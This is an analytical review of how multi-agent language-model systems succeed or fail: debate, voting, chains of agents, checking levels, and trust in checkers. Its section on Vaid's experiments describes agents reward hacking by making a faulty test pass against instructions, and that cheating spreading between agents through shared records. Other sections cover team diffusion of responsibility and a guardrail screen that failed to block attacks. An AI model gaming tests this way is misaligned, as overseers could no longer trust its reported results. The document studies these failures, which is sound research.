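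A vote can become less accurate during a debate even if the individual agents do not. Five independent agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 84 per cent of the time. If they talk until they all agree, and the discussion favours neither right nor wrong answers, the group will be right only 70 per cent of the time, because it now has one opinion instead of five. Choi and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds, while the accuracy of Qwen's vote fell from 76.9 per cent to about the level of a single agent. *Who Convinced Whom?* likewise found that debate improved little on the initial vote but consistently increased the number of cases in which all agents agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than the same agreement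 beforehand.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. When they stopped correct answers from changing, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6 per cent. This sets the spoiling rate s to zero, and under the two-rate formula accuracy then approaches 100 per cent as long as some wrong answers are still repaired. But the method requires knowing which answers are right. Two practical versions used the majority's answer instead, and neither averaged more than 76.3 per cent, just below the plain vote.

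Voting is not the best way to combine opinions, because it ignores how confident the agents are. Suppose three agents favour answer A with 55 per cent confidence and two favour B with 95 per cent. The vote picks A, but if the agents have independent information and their confidence is accurate, multiplying their probabilities for each answer shows that B is about 200 times as likely. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, multiplied estimated probabilities in this way and did better than both voting and debate on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They also prove that neither voting nor debate can be more informative than the agents' combined private information. When the agents' knowledge overlaps, multiplication counts the same evidence several times and gives an overconfident result.

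Reports are harder to combine than answers to multiple-choice questions. Five versions of the council's speed-limit report would probably all be worded differently, so there would be no majority. When Choi and colleagues let agents debate summaries of 30 news articles, the overlap with reference summaries hardly changed from round to round. It also matters whether the discussion preserves the evidence behind a report's conclusion, and accuracy scores do not measure this.

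### What a closed discussion cannot recover

The data processing inequality is the theorem in information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If the council's writer has reduced a dozen documents to the note "injuries down about a fifth, several towns", agents that see only the note cannot work out which towns the documents named. They may guess correctly from general knowledge, but their discussion can't recover what the note left out.

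Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies this to debate. Let E be the evidence and Oᵗ the agents' combined outputs after round t. The mutual information I(E; Oᵗ) measures how much somebody who reads the outputs learns about the evidence. If each round depends only on the outputs of the round before, the process is a Markov chain, and

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ).

Shin lists four conditions: the agents share the same model parameters, they receive the evidence only once, each step depends only on the previous step, and the system combines all agents' outputs in the same way. The inequality depends mainly on the evidence staying out of later rounds. Shin accepts that debates between different models face a similar limit.

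The theorem is correct for a closed discussion, but many debates are not closed. Choi and colleagues' prompt repeats the whole question in every round. If the question includes the source passages, the agents can reread them and recover a fact that the previous round left out. Shin explicitly excludes such debates. The theorem also does not show that long reasoning in a single call must lose information, because the model usually has the evidence in its context throughout, as in Sinha and colleagues' word-adding task.

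Even a closed discussion doesn't necessarily lose information. Shin argues that it must whenever a round merges different outputs into one, as a summary does. But merging two drafts that state the same facts in different words loses no information about the evidence. A system that keeps the full transcript also keeps everything from the first round.

The inequality also doesn't cap accuracy at its current level. The first draft may contain all the necessary facts but draw the wrong conclusion, which a later round can correct. The theorem concerns what the agents know together. If one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived, each can learn from the other, even though their combined information stays the same.

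### Testing the Reasoning Trap

Shin measures evidence grounding with the Supported Faithfulness Score. GPT-4o splits an output into individual claims, and software compares each claim with every passage of the evidence. For each passage, it multiplies the similarity in meaning by 1 if the passage implies the claim and by 0 if it doesn't. The claim's score is the highest of these products, and the output's score is the average over its claims. If an output has two supported claims with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 and two unsupported claims, it scores (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.35. A fully supported output can therefore score well below 1 if it uses different words from its source.

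The main experiment ran 16 methods on 300 scientific claims that the models had to verify. Seven of the methods are enough to assess the argument.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 58.8 | 0.349 |
| DebateCV, a debate design | 51.7 | 0.200 |
| SocraSynth, another debate design | 48.1 | 0.213 |
| Debate with document retrieval | 49.4 | 0.204 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 53.6 | 0.006 |
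| Self-questioning without new evidence | 35.3 | 0.308 |
| Questioning with evidence supplied again | 48.2 | 0.343 |

DebateCV kept 88 per cent of the single model's accuracy, but its grounding score fell by 43 per cent. Shin calls this pattern the Debate Trap, since someone who measured only accuracy would miss most of the damage. The remedy, in which one agent questions weak points in the reasoning and another answers by going back to the evidence, recovered 98 per cent of the original grounding score.

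The table supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem suggests. Self-questioning without new evidence is also a closed process, yet it kept 88 per cent of the original grounding, compared with 57 per cent for DebateCV. Debate with retrieval scored only 0.204, even with access to documents. The form of the discussion seems to matter at least as much as whether it is closed.

Much of the loss also seems to occur before the agents exchange anything. In the SocraSynth debates, GPT-4o scored 0.156 in the first round, compared with 0.349 for the single model. Its score then fell to 0.125 by the fourth round and rose slightly in the fifth. The theorem concerns this decline between rounds, which was much smaller than the initial gap. However, the round-by-round scores are all lower than SocraSynth's overall score of 0.213, so they may not be directly comparable with the table.

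Majority voting scored extremely low partly because of how the metric works. The final output in that condition was a verdict of about 30 characters, with no reasoning to split into claims. Even a careful expert who had read every source would score close to zero by answering only "supported" or "refuted". Shin acknowledges this and derives the near-zero score from it. The result shows only that a bare verdict gives readers nothing to check. Testing whether the agents had stopped using the evidence before they voted would require scoring their arguments from the last round.

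The remedy also has an advantage under this metric, because its checking step tests whether the evidence implies a statement, which is what the score rewards. The remedy's accuracy was 48.2 per cent, lower than DebateCV's and more than ten points below the single model's. Shin describes it as a method for producing defensible reasoning, not for getting the most right answers.

A second experiment used 1,000 claims about topics on Wikipedia. SocraSynth again lowered grounding, but the standardised effect was about a twelfth as large (Cohen's d of −0.09 compared with −1.12). This experiment did not test the full remedy, because the model generated the additional "evidence" itself. Together, the results show that some debate designs can damage grounding badly while leaving accuracy mostly intact. They don't establish how common this is or that the loss of information between rounds is the main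 cause.

### Information and computation

If discussion cannot create new information, it may seem puzzling that revision ever helps. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, resolve this by dividing a system's risk of failure into two parts:

risk = V(H) + e(H).

H is everything the deciding agent has at that point, including the request, the other agents' reports and any source material. V(H) is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with H, by always choosing the action most likely to be correct. The remaining risk, e(H), comes from using H poorly.

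Suppose a planner fails 25 per cent of the time, but an ideal planner with the same reports would fail 10 per cent of the time. Then V(H) is 0.10 and e(H) is 0.15. Reviewing the plan can at best remove the 15 points that come from poor use of the reports. To get below 10 per cent, the planner needs new information from the sources.

In one of Ao and colleagues' examples, a service centre has twelve appointments but staff for only eleven, so it needs an outside provider for the last one. A critic can notice from the existing reports that a plan assigns all twelve appointments to the staff. But if no report names an available provider, more reasoning can't identify one, and an agent has to check the provider records.

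In another example, two providers share one free slot, and the reports leave ten equally likely candidates. However long the planner reasons, it can pick the right slot at most 10 per cent of the time without looking anything up, or 30 per cent if it can check two of the candidates.

This explains why revision can work well on mathematics problems. The problem statement usually contains everything needed for the solution, so V(H) is close to zero and nearly all errors come from poor use of the information. For the council's report, V(H) is high because the discarded documents contained facts that nobody can deduce from the notes. V(H) can also rise during a discussion if each round replaces the agents' reports with a shorter summary, because agents in the next round then have less information.

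In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separated errors caused by the form of the message from errors caused by bad reasoning, using experiments where they could calculate the best possible prediction. In one task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew a product's specifications. When each agent reported only its estimated probability of a match, the best way of combining the estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents passed on the specifications themselves, a language model got all 60 right. Two of the three models tested had reported their probabilities exactly, so for them the form of the message caused the 16 errors.

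More reasoning did help when the information was complete. Chu and Shen gave a model a compressed table with 1,024 entries and asked it to look up one of them. With a reasoning allowance of 4,096 tokens, it got 22 of 25 cases right, and with 32,768 it got all 25. The model also got all 25 right with a much shorter message when the agent that knew the question first asked for the relevant entry and the other agent sent only that entry. Another round can therefore be valuable when it requests a specific missing fact, though a round of general comments on the same draft would not be.

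Outside such controlled tasks, nobody can calculate V(H) exactly, because the calculation requires the probability of every possible state of the sources. Ao and colleagues also assume that reports are accurate and that the sources do not change while the agents work. A developer can still estimate which part dominates by giving the same agents either more rounds or more source material and comparing the results.

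## Do extra agents catch errors or pass them on?

Agents in a debate all answer the same question. In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output, so an early mistake can reach the final result even if every later agent does its own job well.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a chain has ten stages, each stage is right 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The chain succeeds with probability

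0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817,

so nearly one run in five fails. Errors compound here just as they do over the steps of a single model's run.

Now add a gate after each stage, an agent that catches and repairs 80 per cent of that stage's errors. The error rate per stage falls from 2 to 0.4 per cent, and the chain succeeds with probability

0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.961.

The ten gates double the number of agents and remove almost four fifths of the failures. Adding ten more working stages instead would also double the number of agents, but would lower the success rate to 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The number of agents alone is therefore a poor predictor of reliability.

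These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors often are not. If the 2 per cent of errors at every stage fall on the same few hard tasks, the chain still gets 98 per cent of tasks right, and the formula is too pessimistic. The formula is too optimistic if one mistake makes the next more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found when models read their own wrong answers.

Gates can also miss the same errors. Three gates that each catch 80 per cent of errors let through 0.8 per cent if their misses are independent, but 20 per cent if they all miss the same ones, in which case the second and third gates add nothing. A late gate may also detect a symptom without identifying the step that caused it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

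### What happened in 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tested how much extra agents help. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a central coordinator, peers that debate, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and messages between peers. They tested these five arrangements in 260 configurations, across six benchmarks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts and tools the same.

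The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the team designs.

| Task | Single agent (%) | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
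| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The coordinator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, and independent agents lowered the rate on planning from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3 per cent.

Judging by the traces, these two tasks may differ so much because only the financial tasks could be split into independent parts. One agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third a merger's effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the planning tasks, a single agent could build a stone wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team split this job among three agents, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary. One of the others handled the recipe, and the other handled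 the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the arrangements' computing budgets, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the hybrid team took 44.3, so equal budgets would have given the single agent about 667 tokens per turn and the team about 108. But the paper's figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that the hybrid team used about five times as many tokens for each success, so the study may have matched only the maximum number of tokens allowed. A larger budget can't explain why teams sometimes did worse, though it could explain part of their gains.

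### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, but coordination still takes as much work. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The threshold rule has clear exceptions. Debate among peers raised the success rate on office tasks from 62.9 to 66.4 per cent, even though the single agent was already well above the threshold. On command-line tasks, where the single agent was well below it, the coordinator made results worse.

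The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The threshold comes from a term for how the effect of extra agents varies with the single agent's score, and this term is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's score by itself stays significant, but this shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent also tend to be easier for a team. The 45 per cent figure is best used as a rule of thumb. If it holds, newer models will gain less from teams on these benchmarks than the 2025 models in the study did, because they start from higher scores.

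### What an amplification factor of 17.2 means

Kim and colleagues also give each arrangement an error amplification factor, which estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the traces. The factor is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for a team with a central coordinator and 17.2 for independent agents. The independent agents can't have failed 17 times as many tasks as the single agent, because the single agent already failed more than half of them. Their factor is also puzzling because they never communicate, and the same paper records no coordination failures among them.

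The paper calculates a second factor from the tasks themselves, by dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's. It gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. Its average success rates, 37.0 per cent for independent agents and 46.6 per cent for a single agent, imply

(100 − 37.0)/(100 − 46.6) ≈ 1.18.

For the central coordinator, the same calculation gives 1.01.

Factual errors changed by similarly modest amounts. Independent agents made them 4.6 per cent more often than a single agent, while the three designs where agents or a coordinator checked the work made them 22.7 per cent less often on average. If a single agent made 20 factual errors in 100 answers, independent agents would make about 21 and the other teams 15 or 16.

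Checking therefore reduced errors, but not fourfold. The coordinator was best at preventing omissions, where an agent fails to use something the system has already established. Omissions affected 8.3 per cent of its output, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent at baseline. Extra channels also created errors. Misread messages and conflicting assignments affected 12.4 per cent of the hybrid's output, compared with 1.8 per cent of the coordinator's.

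The software joined the independent agents' outputs together without a vote, so every agent's mistakes went into the final answer. The result for these agents is therefore not evidence against redundancy.

### Predicting which design will work

Kim and colleagues fitted a 20-parameter regression to predict success rates from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in configurations not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

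Yet the regression picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice and 54 per cent for a choice based on the model's ability alone. It can choose well even when its predictions are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the best arrangement first. For example, if it predicts 30 per cent for one agent and 40 per cent for a team, and the true figures are 50 and 70, it still correctly chooses the team.

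The 87 per cent figure also comes from kinds of task that were already in the data used to fit the regression. A developer who always chose the setup that had worked best on similar tasks might do about as well. When Kim and colleagues left a whole benchmark out of that data, the regression could not reliably predict success rates on it. For a new kind of task, a small trial comparing one agent with one team would be safer than relying on the regression.

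### When nobody checks the whole

A team can miss an error that many of its agents could catch, because none of them checks for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

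No agent could meet both the sepsis-detection goal and the cost goal. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Programs written by teams missed more sepsis patients than those written by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a 59 percentage point smaller share of cases than the single agent's, which meant missing 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's performance on one task,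 or as a single agent, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to act less when others could act instead. The manager had divided the program into eight modules, and the programmers mostly kept to their own. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to have anyone run the complete program on real data, notice missed patients or try to fix the problem once it had appeared, even though a team had nine chances to do so.

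Across all models, the single agent's advantage was 24.1 points. It shrank to 3.9 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested, noticed or tried to fix the problem, so these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

Even the 84 per cent figure does not prove a cause, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours. They also gave each run's final result to the language model that labelled the behaviours. The model had to support every label with a quotation, but a result showing that a program had missed many patients may still have influenced the labels.

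The attempted remedies are better evidence, because the researchers controlled them. Reviews by a partner, by other programmers or by the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system didn't either. The most reliable change was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, adding only the safety lead raised the score by 26.4 points over the ordinary team, and using both measures raised it by 31.8. On the news task, the gains were only 1.5 and 8.5 points, less than the single agent's advantage of 12.4.

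The council's system had a similar gap. Its critic checked whether the report read well and had links, but no agent had the job of opening the links.

### When errors spread from agent to agent

Agents that share a record of one another's work can also copy a bad method. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

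Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna, and registered the designs in advance. Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams whose shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The chain formula assumes that an error disappears once a gate catches it, but in Vaid's experiments a caught cheat could still do harm if it stayed in the record. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, while the code shows agents a method that works, which they can still see after a rejection.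 The experiments did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would prevent this.

Vaid also placed a permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents cheated 44 per cent of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12 per cent were cheating after three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

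Whether agents catch errors or pass them on also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experimental design made cheating unusually tempting, because an honest agent could not pass. The experiments show how quickly a bad method can spread once it appears, but they don't measure how often one appears in ordinary work. They also show why ten agents that read the same record can't count as ten independent checks.

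### A network that fills in missing verdicts

The case for redundancy is strongest when agents check overlapping parts of a task and say nothing when unsure. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, model such systems with the theory of low-density parity-check codes, which protect data sent over an unreliable channel. The sender adds many small checks, each covering a few bits, so that the receiver can recover missing bits.

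In the model, a task consists of many claims that are each right or wrong. One group of agents judges single claims, and a second group checks whether several claims hold together. A verdict can go missing because an agent abstains, a check returns no result, or a message gets lost, but every verdict that arrives is correct.

One of their examples is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. The agents for steps 1 and 2 confirm their steps, while the agents for steps 3 and 4 abstain. A check covering steps 1 and 4 passes, which proves that step 4 is right. A check covering steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are right, the error must be in step 3. The team finds it even though the agent for that step abstained.

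If the agent for step 2 had also abstained, the failed check would have shown only that step 2 or step 3 was wrong. Further rounds of messages would not help, because no remaining check separates the two. Coding theorists call such a group of unresolved steps a stopping set. The system would need another check that covers only one of the two steps.

Large networks have a threshold, above which messages stop resolving most of the claims. The classical parity-check code, a special case of the model, gives an idea of how sharp it can be. Let each claim belong to three checks and each check cover six claims, and suppose that only the agents' own verdicts go missing. If xₜ is the chance that a claim's message to a check is still blank after round t, and ε is the share of claims that start without a verdict, then

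xₜ₊₁ = ε(1 − (1 − xₜ)⁵)².

With ε = 0.40, x falls to zero and the network resolves practically every claim, but with ε = 0.45, about 32 per cent of claims stay unresolved however many rounds follow. The threshold is near 0.43, so a small improvement in the agents can make a large difference, but only when ε is close to that value.

Few real verifiers work like a parity check, which reports whether the number of true claims is odd or even, so these numbers illustrate the threshold but don't predict it for a working system. The model also excludes confident mistakes, which is a more serious limitation. Excluding them is reasonable for a proof checker that either accepts a step or times out. But a critic that approves a plausible falsehood would pass a wrong verdict to the other agents, which would then draw conclusions from it.

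### Voting at every step

Voting can correct confident mistakes, as long as most agents don't make the same one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting at every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

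Their system, MAKER, splits the task as finely as possible:

1. An agent receives the position of the disks, the previous move and a description of the strategy. It proposes one move and the position that results.
2. The software discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. Other agents answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning position goes to the next group of agents, without the rest of the history.

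GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, completed every move correctly. This appears to be the longest published error-free run with this method.

The mathematics shows why a small lead is enough. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, all wrong votes agree, and errors are independent. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the whole task of s steps succeeds with probability

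(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, a million-step run without voting would have practically no chance of succeeding. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes raises the chance to 34 per cent. Requiring a lead of four raises it to 99 per cent, using about four votes per step. For a task a thousand times as long, a lead of five would still give about a 90 per cent chance, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

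The agents have to vote at each step. If each agent instead took 100 steps before a vote, only about 37 per cent of the sequences would be free of errors, and two agents with different mistakes would seldom agree on the whole sequence. The computation needed to reach a reliable majority grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent.

Errors in the million-step run were nearly, but not entirely, independent. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. But in the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Length may be only a symptom of confusion, but it can still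 be used to filter out answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Shared errors matter more as the target gets stricter. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the agent company Lyzr aim for 3.4 errors per million actions by having up to 13 agents vote. If each agent errs 5 per cent of the time independently, 13 agents would produce a wrong majority about once in a million actions. But if they all made the same mistake on one action in 10,000, the system would make at least 100 errors per million, about 30 times the target. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves, for one model of correlated errors, that adding agents cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level.

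A team can also lose information when it combines votes in stages. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who report to three leads. Suppose two workers are wrong in the first group, two in the second and none in the third. Five of the nine are right, so a direct vote gives the correct answer. If each lead passes on only the group's majority answer, two of the three leads report the wrong answer, and so does the team. Passing on the vote counts avoids this.

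MAKER's result applies to carrying out a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every step was the same kind, and each had one correct answer that software could compare exactly. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, so the achievement is the agents' reliability. Finding the right steps for an open-ended task is a separate problem, and the researchers report only preliminary experiments on it, using multiplication of large numbers.

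In many tasks, software also cannot compare the wording of two answers to tell whether they agree. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples raised the score on a set of programming problems by only two percentage points, partly because correct programs can be written differently and so split the vote. Patel and colleagues instead group answers with similar meanings. That would help with sentences in the council's report, but it may also group "injuries fell by 20 per cent" with "injuries fell by 25 per cent".

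## What makes an output checkable, and how far can a checking agent be trusted?

MAKER could settle each move by a vote because software can compare two positions of the disks exactly. Most outputs cannot be compared this way, so a checker has to judge them by other means, and how much it can establish depends on both the output and the checker.

### Why some outputs resist checking

Some claims cannot be checked against any record, such as a statement in the council's report that one town's scheme is a sensible compromise. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes software that inspects designs before printing. The software compares resolution and the number of colours with industry norms, but a person decides whether the design looks good. A developer can sometimes replace such a question with a narrower one. For example, instead of asking whether a report is "comprehensive", which nobody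 can settle, the developer can have a program check whether it covers every town on a list.

Other claims, like the council's 20 per cent figure, have a definite answer but no link to the evidence for it. The link can also weaken during the work, as it did in some of the debates that Shin measured. It is easiest to secure when the writer first uses a source and can save the passage, the dates and any calculation next to the claim.

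A checker may also share the writer's errors. Suppose ten of a report's 100 claims are wrong, and the checker catches 80 per cent of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none of them, about two errors remain. If it shares six because both learned the same falsehoods, nearly seven remain.

Finally, the work may be too long for anyone to read in full. A reviewer can check a random sample, but samples easily miss rare errors. If two of a report's 20 claims are false, a reader who checks five at random has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one. The reader would have to check 14 to raise that chance to 90 per cent.

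Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, use sampling to answer a different question, which is whether a text really came from the model that supposedly wrote it. A validator restarts the same model partway through the text and compares the new words with the old ones. Rerunning the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer took 2.6 seconds, compared with 32 for the whole answer. If k is the number of segments in the text, f the number that someone has altered, and each of q validators checks r segments at random, the chance of detection is

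1 − [C(k − f, r)/C(k, r)]^q,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. With 20 segments, two of them altered, ten validators that check one segment each will detect the change 65 per cent of the time. The method requires identical hardware and software, and it establishes only who wrote the text. If the stated model made up a figure, the rerun will reproduce the figure and the check will pass.

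### A scale of checks

Yin proposes a scale from L0 to L5 that sorts checks by what their verdict rests on and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Basis of the verdict | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's opinion, of its own work or another model's | Nothing | A critic approves a draft |
| L1 | A fixed rule derived from the task | The output fits the rule | Every factual sentence has a link |
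| L2 | Something independent of the models, such as a known answer, a measurement or a test run | The items checked are correct | A figure matches the official table |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | Nothing is missing, for that property | A solver finds every solution of an equation and compares them with the answer |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing anywhere in the domain | A proof checker accepts a proof |
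| L5 | A check for any property of any output | Impossible | None |

Recent work mostly uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, to check proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

L5 is impossible for three reasons. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Formal proof alone cannot establish facts about the world, and questions of taste have no answer to check against.

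The main dividing line on the scale is between L2 and L3. A check for correctness establishes that every answer the system proposed is right, while a check for completeness establishes that the system proposed every right answer. In one of Yin's mathematics problems, the right answer was two values, 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. Substituting values into the problem confirmed 2 but could not reveal the missing 0, because the system had not proposed it. A program that solved the equation and compared the full set of solutions with the system's answer found the omission.

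Users often mistake the first kind of check for the second. Suppose a clerk confirms the injury figures for all eight towns in the council's report against official tables. The writer may still have left out a ninth town where injuries rose. A program could detect the omission if the council supplied a list of towns in advance, but that list might also be missing a town. Yin therefore argues that checks on open questions about the world can't rise above L2.

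Tests of program code are harder to classify. A test run doesn't depend on the model's opinion, which puts it at L2, but it shows only that the program passes those tests. Yin notes that most HumanEval problems have only three to five conditions to satisfy. In Vaid's experiments, one test was wrong, so only an incorrect program could pass it. If a model wrote the tests, the standard also came from a model, so the claim that the program does what its user wants is still at L0.

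The levels don't measure accuracy. A careful model judge at L0 can be right more often than a badly chosen rule at L1. Classifying a check also takes judgement. Four language models that applied Yin's refined instructions agreed fairly well with one another (Cohen's kappa of about 0.77 to 0.84), but a model's agreement with Yin was only 0.43 to 0.55, and no independent people have tried classifying checks this way. The scale is most useful as a set of questions about any system that advertises "verified" answers: who set the condition, whether a pass means the answer is complete as well as correct, and what range of cases the pass covers.

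### Who checks the checker?

If the council's critic may be unreliable, a second critic can review it, but there is the same reason to doubt the second. Yin calls this trust recursion. Adding more models doesn't end it, because another language model is external to the first but not independent of it, and their errors may have the same cause.

According to Yin, the regress can end in a program that fully decides the question, in a definition, or in a convention that everyone accepts, just as measuring instruments trace back to agreed units. For the council, it would probably end in the police's injury records. Those records miss some minor injuries, so ending there means deciding that they are good enough, and the report should say so.

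Even with a proof checker, somebody has to confirm that the statement proved is the intended one, because the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes it. Yin points to Safe, a 2025 system that translates each step of a model's reasoning into Lean. A model writes the translations, so if it mistranslates a step, the kernel may accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

Yin ran into this problem in an experiment where a language model split mathematics problems into parts, a program checked the parts, and the model combined the results. The checking program had passed all 42 of its tests. Yet the system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of model working alone solved all 20 each time. The program had checked the wrong subproblems or never saw the final answer. Checking could not have raised accuracy, since the model alone already had a perfect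 score, but the experiment shows how an accurate checker can still let wrong answers through. The checker needs the finished output and the original question, not just the parts a model chose to send it.

Simple rules can work well when they use the right information. In a set of fictional medical cases, Yin had a program flag any confident diagnosis that lacked the necessary laboratory results. By checking whether those results existed instead of how convincing the diagnosis sounded, the program found all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked correct. However, three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and Yin both designed the rule and decided the disputed case.

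### Self-review and model judges

The easiest check is to ask a model to reread its own answer. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that this often fails without external feedback and can lower accuracy. Both Yin and Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, cite this result as a reason to put checks outside the model.

Later results make the finding less general. Yang and colleagues (2025) and Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that revision helps models that start well below their limit, but not those already at or above it. Self-review can therefore be worthwhile for improving answers, but it is a poor way to certify them, because a model that missed an error once may miss it again and report that the answer is correct.

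A separate model judge avoids some of this and can be very accurate on a narrow question. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, and the cheats were visible in the code it reviewed. By contrast, the agents in the failed ITBench runs often misjudged whether their own explanation of a breakdown was right. The results come from different models and tasks, but they fit the idea that a judge does better when the material it receives contains the evidence it needs.

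Yin also tested NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework from NVIDIA in which one language model screens another's inputs and outputs. The input screen stopped every attack, in 30 runs of each kind, and the fact-checking screen caught every contradiction. The output screen stopped none of the attacks, so Yin's summary that the checks blocked every attack is hard to accept. A developer could also switch on fact-checking without activating the component that performs it, and all 30 contradictions then passed without warning.

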